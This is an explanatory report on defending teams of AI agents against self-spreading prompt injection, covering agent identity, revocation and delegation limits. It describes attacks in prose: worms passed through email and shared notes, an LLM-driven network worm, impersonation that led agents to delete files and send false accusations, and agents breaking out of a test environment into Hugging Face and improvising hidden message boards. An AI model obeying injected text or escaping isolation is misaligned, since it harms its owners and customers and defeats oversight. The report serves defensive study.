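# Defending AI agents against botnets: separate identities, isolated memory and limits on passing instructions

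## How AI agents can become a botnet

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. A chatbot asked about a late invoice writes a reply, while an agent can search the mailbox, open the accounting system, send the reminder and save a note for itself that the reminder went out. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, loads the agent's files, runs the tools the model calls and delivers its messages. How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on the harness, as Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. A model on an isolated machine cannot send data anywhere, even if someone trained it to, but an uncompromised model can do great damage if its harness has too many permissions.

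A model's context is all the text it has available when it decides what to do next. This includes the user's request, the owner's standing instructions, the results of earlier tool calls, and any web pages, documents or messages that the harness has fetched. A conventional program can keep its commands separate from its data, but a language model takes in both as one stretch of text, so it can treat a sentence in a fetched email as an order from its owner. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction.

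An injection would end with the session if the harness then discarded the whole context, but most harnesses save files, notes or settings and later read them back into the context. This saved material is the agent's persistent state, and some agents consist of little else. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on how such agents might copy themselves, puts the text files that define an agent in the OpenClaw framework at about 50 kilobytes. Hostile text that gets into those files remains after the session ends. Matsuoka treats this as a different problem from a temporary hijack because the clean-up differs, even though both can produce the same record of tool calls. Restarting the agent clears a hijacked context, but neither a restart nor a new model removes hostile text from a saved note.

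The other terms come from older computer security. A computer worm is malware that copies itself across a network without human help. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries through a single software flaw, according to CleverHans, the website of a machine-learning security laboratory. A botnet is a set of compromised computers that an outsider can direct through a channel called command and control. An operator can use such a channel to give a worm new tasks every day, while a worm without one only does what its author originally programmed.

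Worms and botnets both have equivalents among AI agents. An agent worm is an instruction that makes each agent that follows it pass it on to others. An agent botnet is a set of compromised agents that an outsider can direct. Neither requires anyone to install a program. The infection is a piece of text, so an agent can be infected even if its computer has every security update.

Researchers built the first examples in 2024. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi named theirs Morris II, after the Morris worm that hit the early internet in 1988. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this work RAGworm and describes a prompt that copied itself from one AI email assistant to another. It spread through forwarded messages and through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the model's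 context. Later in 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed with Prompt Infection that a prompt can also copy itself between agents in a team, where one agent's output is the next one's input.

### The cycle of infection

A small software company might use three agents. The mail-reading agent summarises what customers report in the support inbox. The coding agent uses those summaries to change the program. The release agent packages the finished program and publishes it to customers. For convenience, the company has given them one notes folder, which all three can read and write, and one service account, a login meant for software instead of a person. That account can open the mail, change the code and publish a release, because each agent needs to do one of these things.

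An infection in this company runs through five steps, and a different group of defences applies at each.

1. **An agent reads hostile text.** A stranger's email arrives in the support inbox, and the mail-reading agent follows a sentence in it as though the company had written it. Warnings in the context, and training the model to resist such text, make this less likely.
2. **The agent stores it.** The instruction goes into the notes folder among the honest summaries. Separate folders for each agent stop it there, as do write-protected settings and checks on what may enter long-term memory.
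3. **An agent reads it back.** The next day the coding agent's harness loads the notes, and the instruction enters a context that no stranger's email ever reached directly. A provenance record is a verifiable statement of which agent made an item, for whom and from what inputs. With one attached, the harness can tell that the note descends from outside mail and mark it as tainted, which means that it came from an untrusted source or that such a source influenced it.
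4. **An agent acts on it.** The coding agent uses the service account for something that nobody at the company asked for. An identity of its own, with narrow permissions, limits what it can do here. Attenuation narrows those permissions further each time one agent hands authority to another, or after an agent has read untrusted text.
5. **An agent sends it on.** The instruction travels in a file or message to the release agent, and the cycle begins again. Each such passage from one agent to the next is a hop. Restrictions on what messages may contain, human or automatic review of new instructions, and a ceiling on the number of hops all work at this step.

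Anything one agent writes to the shared folder can reach the other two. Because the agents also share an account, an agent whose only job is to summarise mail can publish software to every customer, and the logs show the same name for all three. Separating the folders but keeping the shared account would slow the spread without limiting the damage that the first agent to read the hostile email could do.

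The outsider in this example already has crude command and control, because the mail-reading agent opens whatever arrives in the inbox, including the outsider's next email. To cut an infected agent off from further orders, defenders therefore have to treat everything it normally reads as a possible channel, which is much harder than blocking one suspicious server.

Matsuoka's analysis gives a reason to worry about the last step as much as step 4, which tends to attract the most attention because something visibly goes wrong there. Damage and spread are separate branches of the attack, so an instruction can spread before it does harm, after it, or without doing any. An agent that can only draft text is harmless by itself, but it can still pass the instruction to an agent that holds cloud credentials. If the company only blocks the coding agent's destructive command, the note that caused it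 stays in the folder, where the release agent can find it. Deleting the original email does not help either once the note exists.

A hostile instruction can also reach thousands of agents at once, without passing from one to another, if someone puts it into a plugin or shared memory record that they all load. Matsuoka distinguishes text planted before a component's release, text seeded into an agent's memory afterwards, and text that agents pass to one another. Limits on messages between agents block only the third. He therefore proposes combining several controls that work independently of the model: external checks on what an agent may do, records of where stored state came from, isolation to limit spread, and backups that the agents' own credentials cannot reach.

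Whether an infection grows depends on how many further agents each infected agent infects on average. If all agents are alike, an average below one means that the outbreak dies out. Mixed populations behave less simply. Write *b*ᵢⱼ for the number of agents of type *i* that one infected agent of type *j* goes on to infect. For two types, the outbreak eventually multiplies in each generation by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers, its spectral radius:

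ρ = ½ [ *b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂ + √((*b*₁₁ − *b*₂₂)² + 4*b*₁₂*b*₂₁) ]

Suppose that each infected mail reader infects 0.5 other mail readers and 0.6 coding agents, and that each infected coding agent infects 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 mail readers. Within either group alone, the infection would fade. Across both groups, each infected agent infects 1.1 others (ρ = 1.1), so the infection grows. In a similar case that Matsuoka works through, ρ is 1.092, and isolation and controls on stored state reduce it to 0.381. The inputs are assumptions, so these figures don't measure how fast a real outbreak would spread. They do show why a company that tests each type of agent separately can miss an infection that depends on traffic between them.

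There is less evidence from real incidents than from laboratory ones. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case of the full sequence he models, from a dormant instruction to coordinated destruction by many agents. Parts of that sequence have happened outside the laboratory, including worms that spread through software packages and agents that published packages of their own. The argument for building the defences now is that these parts could be combined.

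### Malware and swarms that go by the same name

News coverage uses "AI botnet" and "AI worm" for at least two other things, and the defences above do little about either.

One route is malware that uses a language model to break into machines. The clearest example is the prototype that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026. Like WannaCry, it exploits weaknesses in computers, but it carries no fixed list of them. It uses an openly downloadable model to analyze each target, propose an attack, and try something else if that fails. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, notes that the undisclosed model dates from 2025 and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable processor, it installs a copy of the model there, which worm copies on weaker devices nearby can then use. Because the model runs on captured machines, the attacker pays nothing for each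 new infection.

The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows systems and smart devices. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 of them (62% of the network). The paper's figure of 73.8% of the network matches the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited. The worm also used three vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training had ended, by reading the published advisories during the run.

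These numbers come from a network that was easy to attack. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Individual break-in attempts succeeded 44% of the time, and the worm compensated by sending new copies to attack the same target. It was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network. Even so, David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not work on the study, called it a "wake-up call" in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, and pointed out that defenders can use the same technology to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do.

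Memory checks and provenance records would not have stopped this worm, because it carries its own agent and does not need to persuade anyone else's. Guan and colleagues recommend faster patching, fresh authentication for every access request, and dividing networks into small segments so that one captured machine can reach few others. These measures overlap with agent defences mostly in how they handle credentials. The worm systematically tried stolen logins on other machines, and an account that gives access to only one system is less useful to it than the shared service account in the three-agent company.

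Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned on 12 October 2026 that small models may be only "months away" from copying themselves across smart ovens, televisions and vacuum cleaners, with "no centralized point to shut off" (CBS News, *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, 2026). In one experiment, a lightweight model ran across 15 smart TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, and the researchers expected a worm on such hardware to replicate slowly, like a "digital slime mold" (Landymore, *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, 2026). The experiment is evidence that cheap household devices can supply the computing power for a worm, but the research demonstrates no fully autonomous worm in the wild (Red Code, *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices*, 2026).

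On 21 October 2026, the security company Symantec published a case found in the wild. It had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service on the internet. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests and, in the summer, captured the full instructions of an attacking agent. This agent looks for exposed model servers and uses them for its reasoning, so someone else pays the bill and the attacker has no account for a provider to ban. The instructions covered about 74 tools, some of them for managing botnets, and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Because the honeypot did not run the tools, the capture shows what the operators intended but not how often it worked.

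Recruiting a model server in this way differs from infecting an agent because the attacker is using the server's computing power. The server need not have notes, permissions or other agents it works with for the attacker to exploit. Its owner can fix the problem by no longer leaving it open to the internet.

The last use of "botnet" is for a swarm of agents that answers to its own operator, or did at first. Criminals and state hackers already run such swarms. Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Google and Anthropic both described new cases in September 2026. An operator who wants to attack others is unlikely to restrict his own agents' permissions, and he can give them as many identities as he likes. In this case, agent identity at most gives defenders a reason to turn away agents that cannot show a trusted one.

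Swarms can also escape the control of operators who mean no harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had improvised a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, as Franzen (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Other agents had earlier used a dormant German programmers' wiki as a message board, although their internet access was supposed to be effectively read-only. No outsider had infected any of these agents, so the episode falls outside the five-step cycle. It still matters for defenses that rely on isolation, because removing the shared notes folder achieves little if the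 agents can find another place to write.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes worms that people release on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. For a company's defenders, it is more useful to distinguish attacks by whose agents carry them out. If the company's own agents are following instructions in a stranger's text, the company can change the folders, accounts and messages those agents use. It can't do this with an attacker's agents, so it has to rely on defending its network.

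### The dispute over Amodei's forecast

The Hugging Face incident led to the best-known prediction about AI botnets. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. In the passage that Franzen quotes, he worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it with a "persistent botnet". He put the potential damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

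Several security specialists told Sabin that this was implausible. Numa Dhamani of the mobile-security firm iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and expensive because it runs across many different networks, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched". Sabin adds that the OpenAI agents that prompted the forecast were in a hacking test with their safety classifiers off. The computing professor Vishal Misra similarly objected in Ortutay (2026), *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, that the agents did what their training had prepared them to do, in sandboxes with "extremely lax" security.

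Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argued that swarms of AI agents have "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet" because they need models and a great deal of computing power. An ordinary botnet costs its operator almost nothing to keep, because the hijacked devices do simple work. If attackers run a swarm on a commercial model, the provider can watch the traffic and cut them off, and if they use an open model, they have to pay for the machines.

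Stolen computing power weakens that control. Guan and colleagues had already shown a worm that runs on its victims' processors, and a month after Lee spoke, Symantec published instructions for an agent built to use other people's model servers. In June, the security company Sysdig (2026) saw an attacker use an exposed model to direct a hacking tool. It cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, in more than 130 countries. The count does not measure how capable the models on those machines are, and an owner who notices can switch a server off. But shutting them all down this way would require 175,000 separate owners to notice, whereas Lee's argument depends on only a handful of providers.

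Some of the specialists who side with Amodei think swarms could do serious damage without compromising the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. The three-agent company is similar to such a supplier, since its release agent publishes to every customer. Lee's point about cost mostly doesn't apply to an infection that spreads among working agents, because the company already pays for the models and the computing power. The provider receives the requests from a customer in good standing, and nothing in the billing distinguishes them from the previous day's requests.

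## Giving each agent its own identity

The model provider sees the software company as one customer, so the company has to tell its three agents apart itself, which it can't do if they share a single service account. Suppose a hostile note leads the coding agent to change the release script on a Tuesday afternoon, and a customer reports something odd on Wednesday. The table shows how Tuesday's log would look with the shared account and with separate identities.

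| Time | Action | Shared account | Separate identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | Writes to the notes folder | agent-service | mail-reading agent, instance 12 |
| 14:03 | Reads the notes folder | agent-service | coding agent, instance 7 |
| 14:05 | Changes the release script | agent-service | coding agent, instance 7 |
| 14:20 | Publishes version 3.2 | agent-service | release agent, instance 3 |

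With the shared account, an engineer might guess that the coding agent changed the script, since changing code is its job, but the account lets all three agents do it. To stop the infected agent, the engineer has to disable the account, which halts the support mail, the coding and the releases, including the release that would repair the damage. Changing the password doesn't help much, because the company has to give the new one to all three agents, including the one that is still infected.

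With separate identities, the engineer disables instance 7 of the coding agent and leaves the other two running. The engineer can also use the log to decide where to look next. Its entries show that the coding agent read the notes folder two minutes before the change, and that the mail-reading agent had written to the folder five minutes before that. To find out which note carried the instruction, the engineer would also need signed records attached to the files themselves, which a later section covers.

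### From registration to revocation

Engineers had solved much of this for ordinary software before agents arrived. A large online service consists of many programs that call one another, and each running program, or workload, has to prove to the others what it is. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives workloads cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the pair as one way to identify agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats every agent as a workload and combines existing protocols instead of proposing new ones. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which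 sets many of the internet's technical standards.

An agent's identity begins with registration. An administrator enters the coding agent in a directory under a unique identifier, names its principal (say, the head of engineering) and describes the software that may use the identifier. In SPIFFE, the identifier combines the organisation's trust domain with a path such as agents/coding. The cryptography works without a principal, so administrators can easily leave it out. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record Naveed Ihsanullah's objection that credentials for running software expire and don't name a lasting owner, and that an audit is only useful if someone can establish who was responsible for the agent.

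The coding agent starts without a password. Instead, a SPIRE component on the same machine inspects the process requesting an identity, for instance which program it runs and under which user account, and compares the result with the registration. Kasselman and colleagues list other evidence an issuer could require, such as integrity measurements of the software, its configuration, or proof from secure hardware. They leave the choice to each organisation. One signal may be enough for a low-risk agent, while a riskier agent may need several independent signals.

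If the check succeeds, the harness receives a credential, signed by the issuer, that ties the coding agent's identifier to a public key until, say, 15:00. The harness keeps the matching private key and signs with it. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one. An API key, the secret string that many programs use as a password, works for anyone who copies it and often stays valid for months. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. A thief could also use one of SPIFFE's credential formats, the JWT-SVID, without the private key, but only until it expires.

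The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credentials, since a prompt injection could make it disclose them.

Next, the agent has to authenticate its messages. A common method is mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. It works well between two programs that connect directly. But a proxy or gateway between them often ends one connection and opens another, so the recipient sees the proxy's certificate instead of the sender's. The recipient can still verify the sender if the message itself is signed. The signed part should include the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, because otherwise someone who records a genuine message can send it again.

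Each service then logs what it received. Kasselman and colleagues' draft at the IETF (2026) sets a minimum for these entries:

- the agent's authenticated identifier, and the user or system it acts for
- the resource, the requested action and the decision on it
- the time, and a number that links related requests
- any risk assessment behind the decision
- any revocation, with its cause.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing logs often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what.

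Short-lived credentials make revocation simpler, because the issuer only has to refuse the next renewal. If a credential lasts *T* minutes, the agent keeps its access for at most *T* minutes after the issuer decides to revoke it, and for *T*/2 on average if the decision falls at a random moment between renewals. For a one-hour credential the average is 30 minutes, which is a long time for software that can send several messages a minute. A five-minute credential reduces the average to two and a half minutes.

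Services can close the remaining gap by asking the issuer whether a token is still active, which takes an extra request, or by subscribing to revocation alerts. The IETF draft requires subscribers to enforce these alerts "without undue delay", but a service outside the company may not subscribe. Pamela Dingle warned the July meeting that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially once the agent is no longer available.

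### What counts as one agent

The log above records both a role (the coding agent) and a running instance of it (number 7), and defenders need both. Permissions belong to the role, since every coding agent does the same job. Containment applies to the instance, because the company may be running ten coding agents, only one of which has read the hostile note. The IETF working group on workload identity, WIMSE, was discussing this in November 2025. According to the minutes, one participant wanted credentials to distinguish instances of the same workload, and another asked how far the identifier should go towards letting a service block a single instance. Booth and colleagues ask whether the data describing an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. A fixed identifier for the role and a temporary one for the instance would meet both needs.

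The log should record the model version, but an agent's identity should not depend on it. If each upgrade gave an agent a new identity, an infected agent would return with a clean record and the same notes. Similarly, cutting off instance 7 achieves little if the company starts instance 8 from the same notes folder, so the directory should also record which saved state each instance loads. An engineer could then suspend every instance that shares the infected notes.

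Current practice is weakest for sub-agents, the helpers that many agents start to split up a large task. At the WIMSE meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli said that these helpers act with the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the parent. He proposed a separate record of each delegation, according to the IETF minutes. Without one, the company again has a shared account, this time within a single agent. Tying the credential to a key doesn't solve this if one harness runs both the parent and its helpers and signs for all of them. Each helper needs its own identity with a link to its parent. The next section discusses how much of the parent's authority a helper should receive.

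Some participants in that meeting doubted that every agent is a workload. One objected that the draft conflates the two, and another asked whether an agent that has only a client ID and a secret would count as one. The dispute matters most for agents that a company rents as an online service, because the company can't inspect the process that runs them and has to rely on the vendor's checks.

### How agents judge who is giving orders

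Agents also have to know whose orders to follow. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which 20 researchers tried to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had long-term memory, email and access to the chat service Discord.

One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher changed their own Discord display name to "Chris" and asked for privileged actions. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's user ID did not match Chris's and refused. The impostor then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no history there, relied on the display name and the tone of the conversation, and obeyed. It deleted its memory and configuration files, and the impostor was able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

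A Discord user ID stays the same when someone changes their display name, so checking the ID would have caught the impostor both times. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions. That would help, but these agents could edit their own instructions, and the model would still have to compare the IDs. It would be safer for the harness to check the ID and label each message as from the owner or someone else before the model reads it.

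After the two weeks ended, Shapira used the same impersonation to give Ash a made-up emergency that included an accusation against a named person. Ash emailed the warning to its whole mailing list and beyond, and within minutes recipients were asking her about it. The message came from Ash's real account, so if Ash had signed it, the signature would have been valid. It would not have shown recipients that someone impersonating Chris had given Ash the order.

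In another case, two other agents, Doug and Mira, correctly rejected a false claim but for a bad reason. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents checked by messaging the owner's Discord account, and received a reply confirming that it was the owner. A thief in control of that account would have sent the same reply. The agents also treated each other's agreement as further evidence, although both relied on the same account. A second, independent way to reach the owner, recorded at registration, would have made the check useful.

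Even an agent's own identifier can confuse it. Flux, another agent in the study, saw its own Discord messages tagged with its user ID and concluded that a second copy of itself was writing them. It began posting its source code in public to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to sort out the mistake.

These single cases don't show how often impersonation works. Several researchers failed to pass as an owner before one succeeded. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people out of the channels an agent listens to. Ash and Flux ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira on Claude Opus 4.6, so some of the differences between cases may come from the models. In a separate test, an agent dismissed more than 14 variations of fake authority tags typed into messages. A better model might also have questioned the false Chris, but a harness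 that checks user IDs doesn't depend on the model to spot an impostor.

### Standards in late 2026

NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 with agent identity among its priorities, as Shapira and colleagues note. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published the same month, consists largely of questions, including how to issue and revoke an agent's keys and how to tie its identity to a human's. In the listing for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and says NIST's demonstration project is still planned. The project will start with agents inside organisations and may later cover external agents from untrusted sources.

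The IETF has more detailed text but no finished standard. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has contributors from OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other companies. The IETF's WIMSE working group adopted it and had replaced it with a working-group version by 9 September, according to the draft's status page. In July, the credential formats the draft builds on were still in their last round of working-group comments. A separate IETF session that month considered a new group for communication between agents. In non-binding votes, those present supported forming one by 154 to 51 but opposed the proposed scope by 124 to 38.

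The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used standards for signing in to websites. Its *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) describes its two main contributions on agents, a whitepaper from October 2025 and a submission to NIST in March 2026. Biometric Update's *OpenID forms group to address silos between AI and identity communities* explains that the community group behind them looks for gaps and does not write formal standards. The foundation's existing protocols may matter more in practice. For example, the revocation alerts in the IETF draft use its Shared Signals Framework.

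In A2A, a protocol for messages between agents that the Linux Foundation now hosts, each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes its skills and gives its address. The publisher can sign the card so that other agents can detect a forged or altered one. The signature doesn't prove that the agent at that address does what the card describes, or that nobody has infected it since the card was signed.

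Web Bot Auth is a protocol for agents that visit other people's websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a September draft at the IETF, describes how it works. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address, and the website fetches the keys and checks the signature. The website can then log, limit or block that address, much as it does with IP addresses today.

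The minimum signature in Web Bot Auth covers the destination site but not the text of the request. Anyone who captures one can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Providers can sign more, but the draft doesn't require it, partly because most automated traffic only fetches pages. This would be a serious weakness for messages between agents, because the infection travels in the text. The WIMSE method for signing web messages covers the content, but Yaron Sheffer, who presented it in July, said the two efforts are not aligned.

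### Identities in bulk and the people behind them

Web Bot Auth doesn't stop an operator from abandoning one address and setting up another, because Meunier and Major designed it for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. Agents are also easy to create. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered within weeks of opening. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many false identities. With enough of them, an attacker can get around a block, multiply any per-agent limit, or make one opinion look like the agreement of many, as in Microsoft's test with three false co-auditors (discussed later under reviewing instructions).

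The remedy is to count principals instead of agents. If a thousand agents belong to one principal, they should share one allowance, and their agreement should count as one vote. This is fairly easy inside the software company, because only an administrator can register an agent. The exception is an agent that is allowed to start sub-agents, since an infected one could create new identities faster than engineers can revoke them. The directory should therefore limit how many sub-agents each agent can register, and revoking an agent should also revoke all its sub-agents.

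Counting principals on the open internet requires identifying them, which reduces their privacy. A person might use one agent to book a clinic appointment, look for a new job and contact a lawyer. If the agent presents the same identifier each time, the three organisations can link the visits, and if the identifier leads to a name, they can also tell who the person is. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, recommend tracing agents' identities and actions across time and systems so that investigators can reconstruct how authority passed between agents, but the same records would let others track the person.

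The IETF draft offers some protection by recommending that agents use tokens that expire soon and work with only one service. Services should log a token's identifier or a scrambled version of it instead of the token itself. Where possible, the token should be a meaningless string that the service has to look up with the issuer, so that personal details don't travel with every request. The issuer still knows who the principal is and can act on a complaint, which makes it powerful and an attractive target.

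Web Bot Auth protects users' privacy more crudely. The provider signs requests with its own key, so the website need not learn which customer sent them. But if a provider uses one address for all its customers, a website can't block one infected agent without blocking all the provider's other agents. Meunier and Major leave anonymous authentication out of scope, so the protocol itself gives an agent no way to prove that a real, accountable person is behind it without identifying anyone.

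### Valid keys on infected agents

The main objection to agent identity is that an infected agent still has a valid key. When the coding agent changed the release script, the right program was running and its credential hadn't expired. Keeping the key away from the model didn't help, because the model only had to call a tool and the harness signed the request as usual. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature in their own protocol proves only that someone holding the key signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised.

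*Agents of Chaos* describes an attack that involved no impersonation. A researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a set of rules for its Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions. Ash refused about half the time at first, but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded the instructions. It removed people from the server and sent another agent emails meant to make that agent shut down. It also shared the link with other agents without being told to. Every message came from Ash's genuine account, and signatures would have made those messages more convincing to any agent that trusted Ash.

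The software check when an agent first starts can catch a small part of this problem. If the issuer compares the agent's standing instructions with an approved copy, it can refuse a credential if someone has changed them. It can't check working notes this way because they are supposed to change every day.

The objection therefore rules out using identity as a safety check, which is the mistake an agent makes when it follows any instruction with a colleague's valid signature. Identity is still useful for cutting off an agent once someone suspects it. Suppose each infected agent infects two others an hour for as long as it has access. If all agents are alike, the outbreak dies out only if infected agents lose access in less than half an hour on average. If defenders have to wait for a one-hour credential to expire, the wait averages half an hour, which is too long even if they detect every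 infection immediately. With five-minute credentials, they have about 27 minutes on average to detect an infection. The rate of two an hour is an assumption, but slow revocation leaves less time for detection at any rate of spread.

Other defenses have to detect an attack, and until they do, the coding agent can do whatever its identity permits. Giving the agent a new name but all the shared account's permissions would help investigators but wouldn't reduce the damage.

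## Limiting the authority one agent can pass to another

Suppose the software company now gives each agent only the permissions its own job requires. The mail-reading agent can read the inbox, draft replies and look up past releases, and only the release agent can publish. A hostile email that takes over the mail reader can no longer make it publish anything. But the mail reader can still message the release agent and ask for a release. If the release agent acts on that request alone, it publishes with its own valid permission, and the log shows a normal release by the agent authorized to make it.

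The release agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988, describing a compiler that could write to a protected billing file. A user without access to that file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. If *R* is the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy when it opens resource *s* for user *u* although (*u*, *s*) ∉ *R* and (agent, *s*) ∈ *R*. For example, an agent with access to the personnel database would be a confused deputy if it looked up everyone's salary for an employee without access.

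*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that language models are prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. The paper also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission starts a new agent that has it. The company therefore has to limit what its agents can grant to sub-agents as well as what they can ask other agents to do.

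*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar request in an accounts department. A user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent but omits the restriction that the job was read-only. The payment service finds the finance agent's credential valid and pays, as it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email. To refuse the payment, the service would need to receive the restriction along with the request.

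### What a delegated request may do

A delegated request should carry only the permissions that the principal, every agent in the chain and the task have in common. Write *P* for the principal's permissions, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ for those of the agents, and *T* for those the task needs. The request's authority is then

*E* = *P* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ ∩ *T*

Each further agent adds a set to the intersection, which can shrink the result or leave it as it was, but never enlarge it.

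Suppose a support manager asks the mail reader to tell customers which version fixes their bug. To find out, the mail reader asks the release agent to check the release history.

| Permission | Support manager | Mail-reading agent | Release agent | Task | Delegated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Draft replies | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Read the release history | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
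| Read the code | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Publish a release | no | no | yes | no | no |

For the mail reader, the release agent can only look up the version. If a hostile email leads the mail reader to ask for a release, the check fails in three columns. Even if the request came from the company's founder, who may do everything, the check would still fail in two columns. Without the rule, the check would cover only the release agent's own column, and the release would go ahead.

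The harness has to fix the task's permissions before the agent opens any mail. If the model writes that list afterwards, a hostile email can influence it. (A later section covers taking permissions away once an agent has read untrusted text.)

The rule also blocks some legitimate work. If the head of engineering asks the coding agent to fix a bug and then have the fix released, the release agent refuses, because the coding agent can't publish and so the intersection doesn't include publishing. Giving the coding agent that permission would undo the separation. It is safer for the head of engineering to approve the release directly, which starts a new chain without the coding agent in it. This requires one human decision per release, which is reasonable for an action that reaches every customer.

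### Token exchange

OAuth is the system behind the prompt to let an app see your calendar. If you agree, an authorisation server gives the app a token, a signed or otherwise checkable statement of what the app may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another that suits the next service.

1. The support manager signs in and authorises the mail reader. Its harness receives a token with the manager as subject and the mail reader as actor.
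2. The mail reader asks the release agent about the bug, and its harness attaches the token.
3. The release agent's harness sends that token to the authorisation server with a token for its own identity. It also names the service it wants to use (the release history) and the permission it wants (read).
4. The server validates both tokens and decides whether the release agent may act for the manager. The first token can include a field that names who may.
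5. The server issues a new token. The manager is still the subject, the release agent is now the actor, and a nested field records the mail reader as an earlier actor. The token might last a minute, as one does in the standard's own example.
6. The release-history service checks the new token and answers.

The standard distinguishes this from impersonation, where the token identifies only the manager, so the service can't tell that an agent is involved. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who use OAuth for agents without adapting it end up with either impersonation or overly broad API keys.

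Token exchange lets the company apply the intersection rule but doesn't enforce it, because the standard allows the authorisation server to issue a narrower token without requiring it to. The standard also makes the entries for earlier actors "informational only", so services must ignore them when deciding on access. If the mail reader lacked a permission, the release-history service can't refuse the request on that basis. The authorisation server therefore has to account for the mail reader in step 4, because the services can't do so later.

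Several drafts from 2026 aim to make these records more useful. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record the user, the registered application and the acting agent, but leaves each organisation to decide who may act for whom. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) proposes a delegation history that services can verify cryptographically.

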